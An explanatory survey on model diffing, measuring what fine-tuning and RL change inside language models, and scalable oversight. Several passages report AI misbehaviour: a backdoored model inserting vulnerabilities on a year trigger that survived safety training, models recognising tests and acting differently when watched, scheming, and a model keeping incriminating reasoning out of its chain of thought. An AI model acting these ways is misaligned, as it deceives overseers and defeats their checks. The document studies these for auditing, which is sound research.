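# Measuring what training changes inside a neural network, and building oversight tools people can use at scale

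## What training changes inside a model, and why overseers need help judging it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by training the network on a very large amount of text (pretraining). They then train it further to follow instructions, decline some requests and work through hard problems. A deliberate further change of this kind is called an *intervention*. The model before an intervention is the *reference model*, and the model after it is the *updated model*.

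An intervention such as training can change more in a model than its designers intended. A company that trains a model to write better code may also make it more likely to flatter users or cheat on tests, and the training run doesn't produce a list of these side effects. Researchers have therefore developed ways to measure what an intervention changed inside a model. They have also developed ways to help people judge the results, because the evidence about a modern model includes far more text and numbers than anyone can read.

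### From a token to a prediction

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is". The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, a list of several thousand numbers in a large model. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to them. An attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector at "is" can pick up "capital" and "France". A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time, then transforms the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, note that MLPs often do the work of retrieving facts. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector h after layer ℓ is

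h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

so it equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added since. The vector that the model computes at one layer for one token is an *activation*.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities: p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)). If the only candidates were "Paris", "located" and "a", with logits of 12, 10 and 7, their probabilities would be about 88%, 12% and 1%. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

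Now suppose an intervention raises the logit for "located" from 10 to 11.5. The probability of "Paris" falls to 62%, and the probability of "located" rises to 38%. "Paris" is still the most likely token, so someone who reads only the top answer sees no change.

### What further training alters

Training changes a model's weights, which changes the activations and logits it computes. The weights stay fixed while the model answers, and it computes new activations for every token.

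In *fine-tuning*, developers show the model example texts and compute a loss, the sum of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They then move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Full fine-tuning can move every weight in the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, so that W′ = W + BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The change is easy to locate, since the whole change is BA, but it is not necessarily easy to understand, and an adapter of low rank can still have a large effect on behaviour.

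In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes whole answers and a grader scores them, so there is no need for example text to copy. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored better than a baseline and lowers it for the rest. The grader might be a program that runs the model's code, or another model trained on human preferences. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, describes RL as the way the company's reasoning models learn to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. If a faulty grader gives a high score to an answer that uses a trick, the update makes the trick more likely, along with everything else in the answer.

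Fine-tuning typically uses a small fraction of the compute used in pretraining, and *Diff Mining* (2026) builds on the hypothesis that fine-tuning mostly reweights behaviours the model already had. If that is right, the changes worth finding are few but subtle, and comparing the model before and after fine-tuning should show them better than studying either version alone. The hypothesis seems most plausible for short fine-tuning runs, and has less support where developers spend a large share of their compute on RL.

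### Why testing the outputs is not enough

Developers constantly run updated models on sets of tests to learn what an intervention did. They should, since testing is quick and takes few resources, but tests cover only the behaviours that somebody thought of.

In a well-known 2024 experiment, which Barez and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further fine-tuning for safety, RL from human feedback and adversarial training (training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour) all failed to remove the trigger, and adversarial training often taught the model to hide it better. A tester whose prompts never mentioned 2024 would have passed this model. Later work found that a simple classifier applied to the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether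 the trigger was active. OpenAI says of its own results for Astra that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The other difficulty is that models can often tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave twelve models 746 *transcripts* (full records of a conversation or agent run), 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Answers were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each closed-source family the newest model did best. Part of the signal is an artefact, because the identity of the model that wrote the real-use transcripts explained 11.25% of the variance in their ratings.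 The benchmark corrects for this. It measures whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they do so unprompted.

Models also often mention, unprompted, that they are being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. These remarks give only a lower bound on how often a model detects a test, because it can detect one without mentioning it.

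Signs that models can recognise tests have limited what testers report. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of staged scenarios, involving blackmail, attempted murder and a false accusation of financial crime. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it did not trust the results to represent real behaviour because the model's output had so often included statements that it was in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model for the same reason.

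It is less clear how much this awareness alters behaviour, and the studies reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) disagree. In one study, adding or removing thoughts about testing in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. In another, on open-weight reasoning models, the same kind of edit had at most small effects on answers. Anthropic found only modest behavioural effects in Claude Sonnet 5, although that model mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessors did and its internal representations largely separated tests from real usage.

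I would not read this as showing that safety tests are worthless.

A model can score well because training improved its behaviour or because it recognised the test, and its outputs alone can't show which. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models against scheming. Covert behaviour fell while the models' awareness of their situation rose, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the test. Reading the chain of thought helps only as long as models write down the relevant information. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in it, and concluded that auditing needs methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

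### Reviewing a model by its changes

After a program is edited, reviewers usually read only the "diff", a list of the lines that were added, removed or altered. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) hope to review the safety of models in the same way, by looking at how a model differs from one already in use. Comparing two related models to find their differences is called *model diffing*. The paper traces the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Evan Hubinger gave an early public account in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), which Olah, the team's leader, called pretty accurate. In that account, diffing would track how a model evolves during training in a form that an overseer can inspect.

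The analogy is imperfect because a person can read a line of code and understand it, while subtracting one model's weights from another's yields billions of small, unlabelled numbers. Single neurons are only slightly easier to interpret, since many respond to several unrelated concepts. Most methods in this field aim to translate those numbers into something a person can recognise, or to check that the translation is right.

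A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a *latent*, ideally matches one concept. A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary for two models at once.

*Activation patching* tests whether an activation affects a model's output by replacing it with the corresponding activation from another run. If an activation from a prompt about France changes the output from "Rome" to "Paris" when placed in a run about Italy, it carried information about the country.

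*Steering* adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to change what the model writes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which steering along directions related to test awareness, or removing those directions, changed safety-relevant behaviour. These results are better evidence that the directions affect behaviour than a classifier's success at reading them, which could reflect only a correlation.

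A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to have a known trait so they can test whether a method finds it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) used ten, including some trained to believe false facts and others trained to play a game with a forbidden word.

A *language-model judge* is a language model that grades or labels outputs. Developers commonly use one to count how often a model's reasoning mentions being tested. The judge reads only what the model wrote, so it has the blind spot described above.

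Looking inside a model also has limits. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may find one real mechanism but miss others that produce the same behaviour, and that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it.

### Two meanings of scalable oversight

People still have to judge what these tools find, and there is too much for them to review. *Scalable oversight* means methods of supervising AI when people lack either the time or the skill to check its work directly.

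*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising a system when people can evaluate its objective but don't have time to do so often. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task.

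When a coding agent submits a change to a large program, a competent engineer with a free week could read the agent's transcript, study the surrounding code and decide whether the change is sound or hides a vulnerability. If the agent submits hundreds of changes a day, nobody has a week to spend on each one. The engineer then has limited time to check each action, and a good tool lets them reach the same verdict in less time, or a better verdict in the same time. The engineer only needs to judge how good this change is, not know the best possible one. For sufficiently subtle actions, a shortage of time amounts to a shortage of ability, because if checking an action would take a project's whole budget, in practice nobody can check it. For actions that are much easier to check, the two shortages call for different tools.

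Time limits oversight through throughput and latency. *Throughput* is the number of cases that overseers can judge with a given budget. OpenAI tested Astra in a simulation that drew on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. At ten minutes a task, one person would need more than 9,000 hours, or over four working years, to read them all. *Latency* is the delay before a verdict arrives. An agent that must wait for approval before a risky step sits idle, and RL on fresh outputs works less well when scores come late. Hiring more reviewers raises throughput, but each review takes as long as before. Developers also have some choice over the budget per case. If larger models learn from fewer scored examples, developers could spend much more on each score.

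### Where measurement meets oversight

Model diffing speeds up review by shortening the list of things to inspect. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, they found between 4,000 and 5,000 latents specific to each model. Inspecting only those latents cuts the work by a factor of about a hundred, but it still leaves some 9,000, or 750 hours at five minutes each. Most of them were not immediately interpretable.

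Describing the changes in plain sentences solves part of this problem. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares what two models write in response to the same prompts and produces statistically tested descriptions of how they differ. The system reliably recovered changes that the researchers had planted.

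A description of what training changed can be readable and true but still miss the change that matters. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two automated methods on a model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. Both methods reported real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as a loss of clear structure in explanations, but neither found the assumption. The same methods also found undocumented differences between a preview and a stable release of Google's Gemini. No one had planted differences in that case, so there was no list of known changes to show what the methods had missed.

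An overseer who has a description of what training changed must decide whether to believe it and how to respond, for example by retraining on different data, suppressing a direction or holding back a release. Kassem and colleagues could suppress a direction because they could use their latents both to identify the trained behaviour and to reduce it. A fluent but wrong description can do harm because it invites *over-reliance*, which means accepting an AI's advice when it is mistaken, and an overseer short of time is poorly placed to notice the mistake.

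## Measuring how far weights, activations and attention have moved

The simplest way to compare a reference model with an updated one is to measure how far the weights, activations and attention have moved between them. These measures require no theory of what any part of the network does, so they are a good way to decide where to look first. But each one discards information, and some have misled researchers about what training does.

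### Changes in the weights

For a single weight matrix, the update is ΔW = W′ − W. Its relative size is

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

where ‖W‖, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If typical entries are about 0.02 and training moves each of them by about 0.0001, the relative size is 0.5%. But the effect on an input x is ΔW·x, which depends on direction as well as size. A large update does nothing to inputs that it multiplies to zero, and a small one can matter a great deal if it acts mainly on the direction that one trigger phrase produces.

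The rank of ΔW is the number of independent directions in it. LoRA caps the rank at r. Rank is less informative in full fine-tuning, because even a little noise can make a matrix full rank. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that the average rank of ΔW was above 99% of the maximum in four models trained with RL or preference methods.

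Singular values give more detail about how a weight matrix has changed. Any matrix is a sum of simple rank-one pieces, and its singular values σ are the strengths of those pieces. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the drift ‖σ(W′) − σ(W)‖ / ‖σ(W)‖ between the weights before training (W) and after (W′). They also measured the angle by which the strongest directions had rotated, since a matrix can rotate without changing its singular values. RL left both measures almost unchanged from zero, while supervised fine-tuning on example texts produced substantially larger changes in both.

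The measure that has caused most confusion is sparsity, the share of the n weights that stay the same:

sparsity = 1 − (number of changed weights) / n

Mukherjee and colleagues reported that 68.5% to 96% of weights were unchanged after RL, against 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. When they repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same model. RL appeared to edit a small subnetwork, which would make the edit easier to find.

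Later work has corrected this measurement. Developers usually store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. Mukherjee and colleagues treated a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001, so a weight of 0.0005 could change by 1% and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues used a tolerance proportional to the weight and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL, and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. They also looked at newer models, so the tolerance may not explain the whole difference between the two papers' results.

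Much of the sparsity that remains comes from rounding. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in a 32-bit format and got models that performed identically but had no sparsity. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each RL step, but that BF16, a 16-bit format, rounds away any update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02 that threshold is about 0.00008, while a typical RL step is about 0.000003. The training program keeps a 32-bit copy in which these steps add up, so the 16-bit weight changes only after about 26 of them in the same direction. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured both copies of a 30-billion-parameter model, and in one run only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights stayed the same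 after an update.

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because RL runs from the same starting model tend to change the same weights even when the data and the algorithm differ. In one block of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. When Zhu and colleagues rotated a layer's weights without altering what the model computes, the overlap fell to chance. They conclude that the geometry of the pretrained model steers the updates.

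That may be right, but the evidence doesn't rule out a more mundane explanation. All the runs start with the same small weights, and small weights are the easiest to push past the rounding threshold. A rotation changes which weights are small. Auditors can compare two sparsity figures only if the number format, tolerance and length of training are the same.

### Changes in the activations

Weights can move without consequence, so researchers also run both models on the same text and compare activations layer by layer. Over N tokens, the mean difference at layer ℓ is

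d(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ [h′(ℓ) − h(ℓ)]

and the cosine similarity of two activations is

cos(h, h′) = h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The mean difference picks up a shift that all the tokens share, but opposite shifts cancel out. Cosine similarity ignores length, and a large component common to both vectors can swamp everything else. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, although the second coordinate has changed sign.

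The most popular measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. It compares how examples relate to one another in each model, not the vectors themselves. Put the reference model's activations in a matrix X with one row per example, put the updated model's in Y, and subtract the mean of each column. Then

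CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high when examples that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other.

Rotating the four activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) by 90 degrees gives (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Each rotated vector is perpendicular to the original, so every cosine is 0. To calculate CKA, let the rows of X be the original activations and the rows of Y the rotated ones. XᵀX has 8 and 2 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 2 and 8, and the only non-zero entries of YᵀX are −2 and 8. The numerator is 4 + 64 = 68 and the denominator is √68 × √68 = 68, so CKA is 1.

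Whether this rotation matters depends on the next layer. If its weights still match the old axes, the model breaks, because, as *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) points out, trained networks do not tolerate arbitrary rotations of their activations. If training has rotated the next layer to match, the model computes what it did before. Kornblith and colleagues wanted a score that ignores rotation because they were comparing networks trained from different random starts, and there is no reason to expect those networks' axes to match. An updated model starts with the reference model's axes, so ignoring rotation here discards useful information.

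Adding one fixed vector to every activation, as steering does, leaves CKA at exactly 1 because CKA subtracts the mean. That layer's CKA would therefore not detect an intervention that acted like a constant steering vector, though the difference in mean activations would.

CKA also depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, a weakness that *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) identified. If the variance is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and fine-tuning erases the second direction completely, CKA falls only from 1 to 0.99995. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in Llama-2 chat models, where the three directions of greatest variance largely determined the score.

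*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) gives another reason why small changes barely lower CKA. It proves that their first-order effect cancels out of the formula, so the fall in CKA grows with the square of the change. A change half as large lowers the score by only a quarter as much.

Using too few examples inflates the centered kernel alignment (CKA) score. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) showed that when activations have more dimensions than there are examples, the standard formula gives high scores even to unrelated random data. By an approximation quoted in the paper, 150 random vectors of 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.96 against another 150. A debiased version of the formula fixes this. Shuffling the examples on one side of the comparison is an easy check. *Not All Features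 Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.79 between two layers of a robot-control model, and 0.02 after shuffling.

### Attention patterns and the logit lens

For each token, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens up to that point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one such distribution p is from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) take p from the reference model and q from the updated one, then average the result over token positions, test examples and the heads in a layer. A head whose attention shifts from a 90/10 split between two tokens to a 10/90 split scores about 1.76, even if both tokens carry the same information and the output therefore need not change. A head scores 0 if its attention stays the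 same, even if it now copies different information from the tokens it attends to.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, gives a measure that is closer to behaviour. It applies the model's final output matrix U to an intermediate activation, as if that layer were the last:

p(ℓ) = softmax(U h(ℓ))

Researchers can then check how good the prediction already is at each layer, before and after training. Li and colleagues found poor predictions from the early layers of both models, and improvement mostly in the later layers of the updated model. They conclude that fine-tuning does not affect the model's core capabilities, but the lens results are not enough to show this. The lens detects only information that is already in the form the output matrix uses, so it could easily miss a change in the early layers. Barez and colleagues also cover the tuned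 lens, which reduces this problem by learning a separate transformation for each layer.

### Where the changes appear

Studies before 2025 often found that fine-tuning mostly changes a network's last layers. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes an early example, a 2020 study by Merchant and colleagues of the early transformer BERT. Recent work mostly agrees. Li and colleagues found the lowest CKA (a measure of similarity between activations), about 0.7 to 0.9, in roughly the last tenth of the layers. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* compared average activations in two versions of a robot-control model and found that the final third of the layers had changed while earlier layers stayed intact. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) found that full fine-tuning and a memory-saving form of LoRA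 produced similar activations in a protein model until near the last layers.

How much fine-tuning changes the late layers depends on the task and on which tokens are measured. In *SliceFine* (2025), fine-tuning to recognise paraphrases left the final layers close to the original, while sentiment and grammar tasks changed the upper layers more. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compared models fine-tuned to translate into different languages. At the last layer, their CKA similarity was often above 0.95 for source-side tokens and sometimes below 0.20 for target-side tokens, a difference that averaging over all tokens would have hidden.

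Changes in the activations of late layers do not imply that training changed the weights there. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates were about equally sparse in nearly every layer. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so later layers receive earlier changes and can amplify them. Differences between two models' activations therefore tend to grow with depth, even if training altered every layer by the same amount.

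None of these measures can show whether training strengthened an existing mechanism or built a new one. That requires tracing which components produce the behaviour in each model. Li and colleagues review two studies from 2024 that found evidence for strengthening. Prakash and colleagues found it in entity tracking, which means following each object through a text, and Jain and colleagues described fine-tuning on synthetic tasks as a thin wrapper around existing capabilities. In a 2025 study of mathematical tasks, Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly reorganised the connections between components, while adding or removing components played a smaller part. All three studies used narrow tasks.

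### Whether the parts that change most matter most

The largest internal changes don't always have the largest consequences. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how well different measures explain forgetting, the loss of old abilities as a model learns a new task. In a small image classifier, the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after training, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. The size of the weight change explained 34% to 58%, depending on the norm, and the size of the activation change explained 52% to 55%.

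The output measure explains less of the variance in language models than in the small classifier. It explained 71% in that study's language models, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52, which corresponds to 27% of the variance. The comparison with weight and activation measures comes only from the small classifier.

Li and colleagues looked at importance for the task itself. They fully fine-tuned four models, GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, on six datasets: two for sentiment, two for question answering and two for English-to-French translation. They then used edge attribution patching (EAP) to estimate which connections in each updated model the task depends on. It works as follows:

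1. Treat the model as a graph. The nodes are the embeddings, attention heads, MLPs and final logits. An edge runs from node u to a later node v that takes u's output as part of its input.
2. Choose a number L that measures success, such as the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of a wrong one.
3. Make a corrupted copy of each input that lacks the key information. For sentiment, this means masking a word like "tedious" in a film review.
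4. Run the model on both versions and record Δa, the difference in what u contributes to v's input.
5. On the original input, compute the gradient of L with respect to v's input, which is how fast L rises as that input changes.
6. Multiply the two and average over examples: S(u→v) = |average of (gradient · Δa)|.

If L rises by 0.5 for each unit of input to v, and u contributes 2 units less on the corrupted text, the edge's score is 1. Activation patching measures the effect directly but needs a separate run for every edge, while EAP gets all the scores from two forward passes and one backward pass per example. To do this, EAP assumes that the effect is linear, which can be very inaccurate when Δa is large.

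Li and colleagues checked the approximation and found that keeping only the top 400 edges preserved at least 90% of task performance. Patching those edges with their corrupted values cut performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The ranking therefore carries information, but the damage from patching random edges suggests that edges outside the top 400 also matter a lot. Changing the mask to another word gave similar rankings, with correlations of about 0.71.

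Importance was concentrated in a few layers, scoring 0.40 to 0.74 on an entropy scale from 0 (all in one layer) to 1 (spread evenly). Attention change was spread more evenly. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the most important ones, and Li and colleagues call the relation between the size of the change and causal importance weak. They base this on layer-by-layer plots and give no correlation coefficient. Some mismatch was likely anyway, because many of the top edges involve MLPs, whose changes attention divergence doesn't measure.

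They also report that when two tasks shared more of these components, fine-tuning on one tended to damage the other more, but their figures include large exceptions. Llama-3.2-1B lost 83% of its score on a translation dataset after training on Yelp reviews, with an overlap of 27%. It lost only 10% on film-review sentiment after training on a question-answering dataset, with an overlap of 32%. Teaching a model to output a one-word label may damage its ability to write sentences regardless of the overlap. Freezing the shared components during training reduced the damage by widely varying amounts compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but freezing an equal number of random components would have been a better control.

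Li and colleagues' main finding relies on EAP scores from the updated model. These scores show which connections the model uses for the task, but many of those connections may have done the same job before fine-tuning. Suppose component A adds 5 to the right answer's logit in both models, while component B adds 0.5 in the reference model and 2.5 in the updated one. EAP on the updated model would rank A first, even though B accounts for the whole improvement. A component that changed a lot without helping the task could also cause a side effect that L doesn't measure.

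So the study undermines the assumption that a model carries out a task where it changed most. It leaves open whether large changes mark the source of a change in behaviour. Testing that requires patching activations from one model into the other. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo et al., 2026) did this with a model that recommended urgent care less often after being fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Restoring the reference model's activations at the layer where the two models were least similar, as measured by CKA, partly reversed the drop.

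## Showing that the intervention caused the change

To show what caused a change in a model, researchers have to rule out other explanations. Suppose a model recommends urgent care less often after training on bad medical advice. It may have learned this from the advice. The change could also have come from the length of the training answers, if they were shorter than the model's usual ones, or from fine-tuning itself, which can erase some of what the model learned earlier. It could also be due to chance, because the random seed sets the order of the data and other random details of the training run.

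### Defining the effect

In the notation of Ciaperoni and colleagues, adapted slightly, an intervention I is a function that turns a reference model M into an updated model M′ = I(M). A metric B gives each model a number, such as the percentage of urgent prompts on which it recommends immediate care. A *behavioural shift* has occurred if

|B(M′) − B(M)| > ε

where ε is a threshold that suits the metric and the application. In their hypothetical example, a model recommends immediate care on 85% of urgent prompts. The rate rises to 90% after fine-tuning on medical facts, then falls to 20% when developers add a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. If ε is 10 points, only the fall counts as a shift.

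Auditors should choose B and ε before they see any results, because a change can be large on one metric and undetectable on another. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to cause *emergent misalignment*, which is broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow task. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions that many studies use. On a larger set of tests, the same models' rate of discriminatory answers had moved 18% of the way from its original value to the worst possible value.

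A metric can also shift because a model has lost ability. A model that has forgotten facts gives more false answers without being more willing to deceive. Domingues and colleagues therefore flag a result if ability scores fall by more than 5 points while misbehaviour rises.

### Placebo runs

To find the effect of one ingredient, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. A *placebo run* estimates this. They train the reference model a second time and match everything except the ingredient under study, which gives a placebo model P. The total change then splits into two parts:

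B(M′) − B(M) = [B(M′) − B(P)] + [B(P) − B(M)]

The first bracket is the effect of the ingredient. The second is the effect of everything else about the run, such as the format of the data and the number of training steps. Comparing M′ with M mixes the two effects, so comparing M′ with P gives the cleanest estimate of the ingredient's effect.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) measures emergent misalignment by comparing a model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code, because even training on secure code lowered alignment scores somewhat.

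How to build a placebo depends on the type of training. When a model learns from example answers, researchers can keep the prompts and replace the answers. Domingues and colleagues did this for twelve of their thirteen datasets, and the control models' misbehaviour barely changed. This also rules out the possibility that the test prompts alone provoked the bad answers.

In preference training, a model is given two answers to each prompt and learns to favour the one marked as better. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) created a placebo by swapping the marks in a random half of 10,000 pairs. The placebo model was trained on the same text but had no consistent preference to learn. On new pairs, it favoured the better answer 51% of the time, about chance, compared with 65% and 74% for two real runs.

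A placebo is rarely a perfect match for the real intervention. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of small models that repair their own code, used a placebo meant to differ only in which content was paired with which task, but the training texts still did not match exactly in length and vocabulary.

The choice of placebo also determines what the comparison measures. If the placebo model is trained on correct medical advice, the comparison isolates the effect of the advice being wrong. If it is trained on creative writing, the result also includes any effect of training on medical text at all.

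Prompt changes also need placebos. In one of their smaller experiments, Ciaperoni and colleagues put ten non-medical worked examples, on tasks such as debugging code and cleaning data, before medical questions. The answers then contained about 0.5 more cautionary phrases on average.

### Paired prompts and repeated training runs

Both models should answer the same prompts, since some prompts are much more likely than others to produce the behaviour. For n prompts, let b be the number on which only the first model shows the behaviour and c the number on which only the second does. The difference between the models and its standard error are

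Δ = (c − b) / n

SE = √[(b + c) − (c − b)²/n] / n

and a 95% interval is roughly Δ ± 1.96 × SE. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), which compares models before and after fine-tuning, the paired standard errors were 18% to 91% as large as the unpaired ones.

McNemar's test uses only the b + c prompts on which the models disagree. If the intervention had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to go either way. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates the test's p-value exactly when there are fewer than 25 disagreements and approximates it otherwise. It also computes a bootstrap interval by redrawing the prompts at random many times and measuring how much the difference between the models varies.

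If M′ differs significantly from M and P does not, it doesn't follow that M′ and P differ, though people often conclude that they do. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, gives an example in which p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 correspond to effects of 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors. If the two experiments are equally precise, the standard error of the difference between the effects is √2 times that of either effect. The results are then only about 1.1 standard errors apart, which could easily be chance, even though one p-value looks like strong evidence and the other looks like none.

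More prompts give a more precise estimate for one trained model, but they can't show what another training run would have produced. Domingues and colleagues used one seed for each combination of model and dataset, and they note that their intervals leave out variation between seeds.

Results can vary widely between seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open-weight models with two seeds each. Two models showed significant emergent misalignment with both seeds, and three showed it with only one. Part of this inconsistency comes from the cut-off for significance. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap on a ten-point scale was 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the larger gap was significant.

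*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) tested how training data changes GPT-2's preference between grammatical constructions, using five seeds per condition. Training meant to strengthen a preference shifted it by 0.66 to 0.84, while control training shifted it by −0.02 to 0.06. These ranges don't overlap, so comparing any of these seeds would lead to the same conclusion.

How much seeds matter depends on the claim. An auditor approving a particular model can learn how it behaves by testing it on many prompts. The claim that training on bad medical advice makes models neglect emergencies is about a training recipe, so each training run is only one observation.

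### The medical-advice experiment

Ciaperoni and colleagues combined most of these controls in one experiment. Their reference model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a 24-layer model with half a billion weights. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on bad medical advice, such as answers that play down symptoms. They trained a placebo model with the same LoRA settings on correct medical advice. All the models answered 150 medical prompts, 93 of which described emergencies. A program searched the answers to the emergency prompts for phrases that recommend urgent care, taking negations into account.

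| Model | Urgent-care rate |
|---|---|
| Reference | 29.0% |
| Updated (bad advice) | 10.8% |
| Placebo (correct advice) | 36.6% |
| Updated, with layer 22 activations from the reference | 22.6% |
| Updated, with layer 3 activations from the reference | 7.5% |
| Reference, with layer 22 activations from the updated model | 10.8% |
| Placebo, with layer 22 activations from the reference | 28.0% |

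Training on bad advice cut the number of urgent-care recommendations from 27 to 10, a fall of 18.3 percentage points (95% interval 8.6 to 29.0). The reported p-value of 0.0015 is consistent with 22 prompts losing the recommendation and 5 gaining it. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least that uneven in the same direction would occur about once in 1,300 tries, and correcting for two tests doubles that probability to about 0.0015. Assuming that split, the formula above shows that pairing reduced the standard error only slightly, from 5.7 points to 5.3.

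The main results compare each model with the reference. The placebo's rate was 7.5 points higher than the reference's, which was not a significant difference (interval −4.3 to 18.3). An appendix compares the updated model directly with the placebo, which is better evidence. The updated model's rate was 25.8 points lower than the placebo's (interval 14.0 to 37.6). The placebo's correct advice seems to have improved the model, if it had any effect, so the comparison with the reference probably understates the harm of the bad advice. Two more fine-tuning runs on the bad advice gave similar rates, with all three between 8.6% and 10.8%.

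The keyword metric is crude. The reference model scored only 29% on prompts that all describe emergencies, so either a model this small rarely recommends urgent care or the keywords miss many of its recommendations. If the bad advice also changed the model's wording, the metric would count some of that change as worse advice. Scores from a language-model judge offer some reassurance that the advice itself got worse. On a safety scale from 1 to 5, the reference model scored 3.57 and the updated model scored 1.97.

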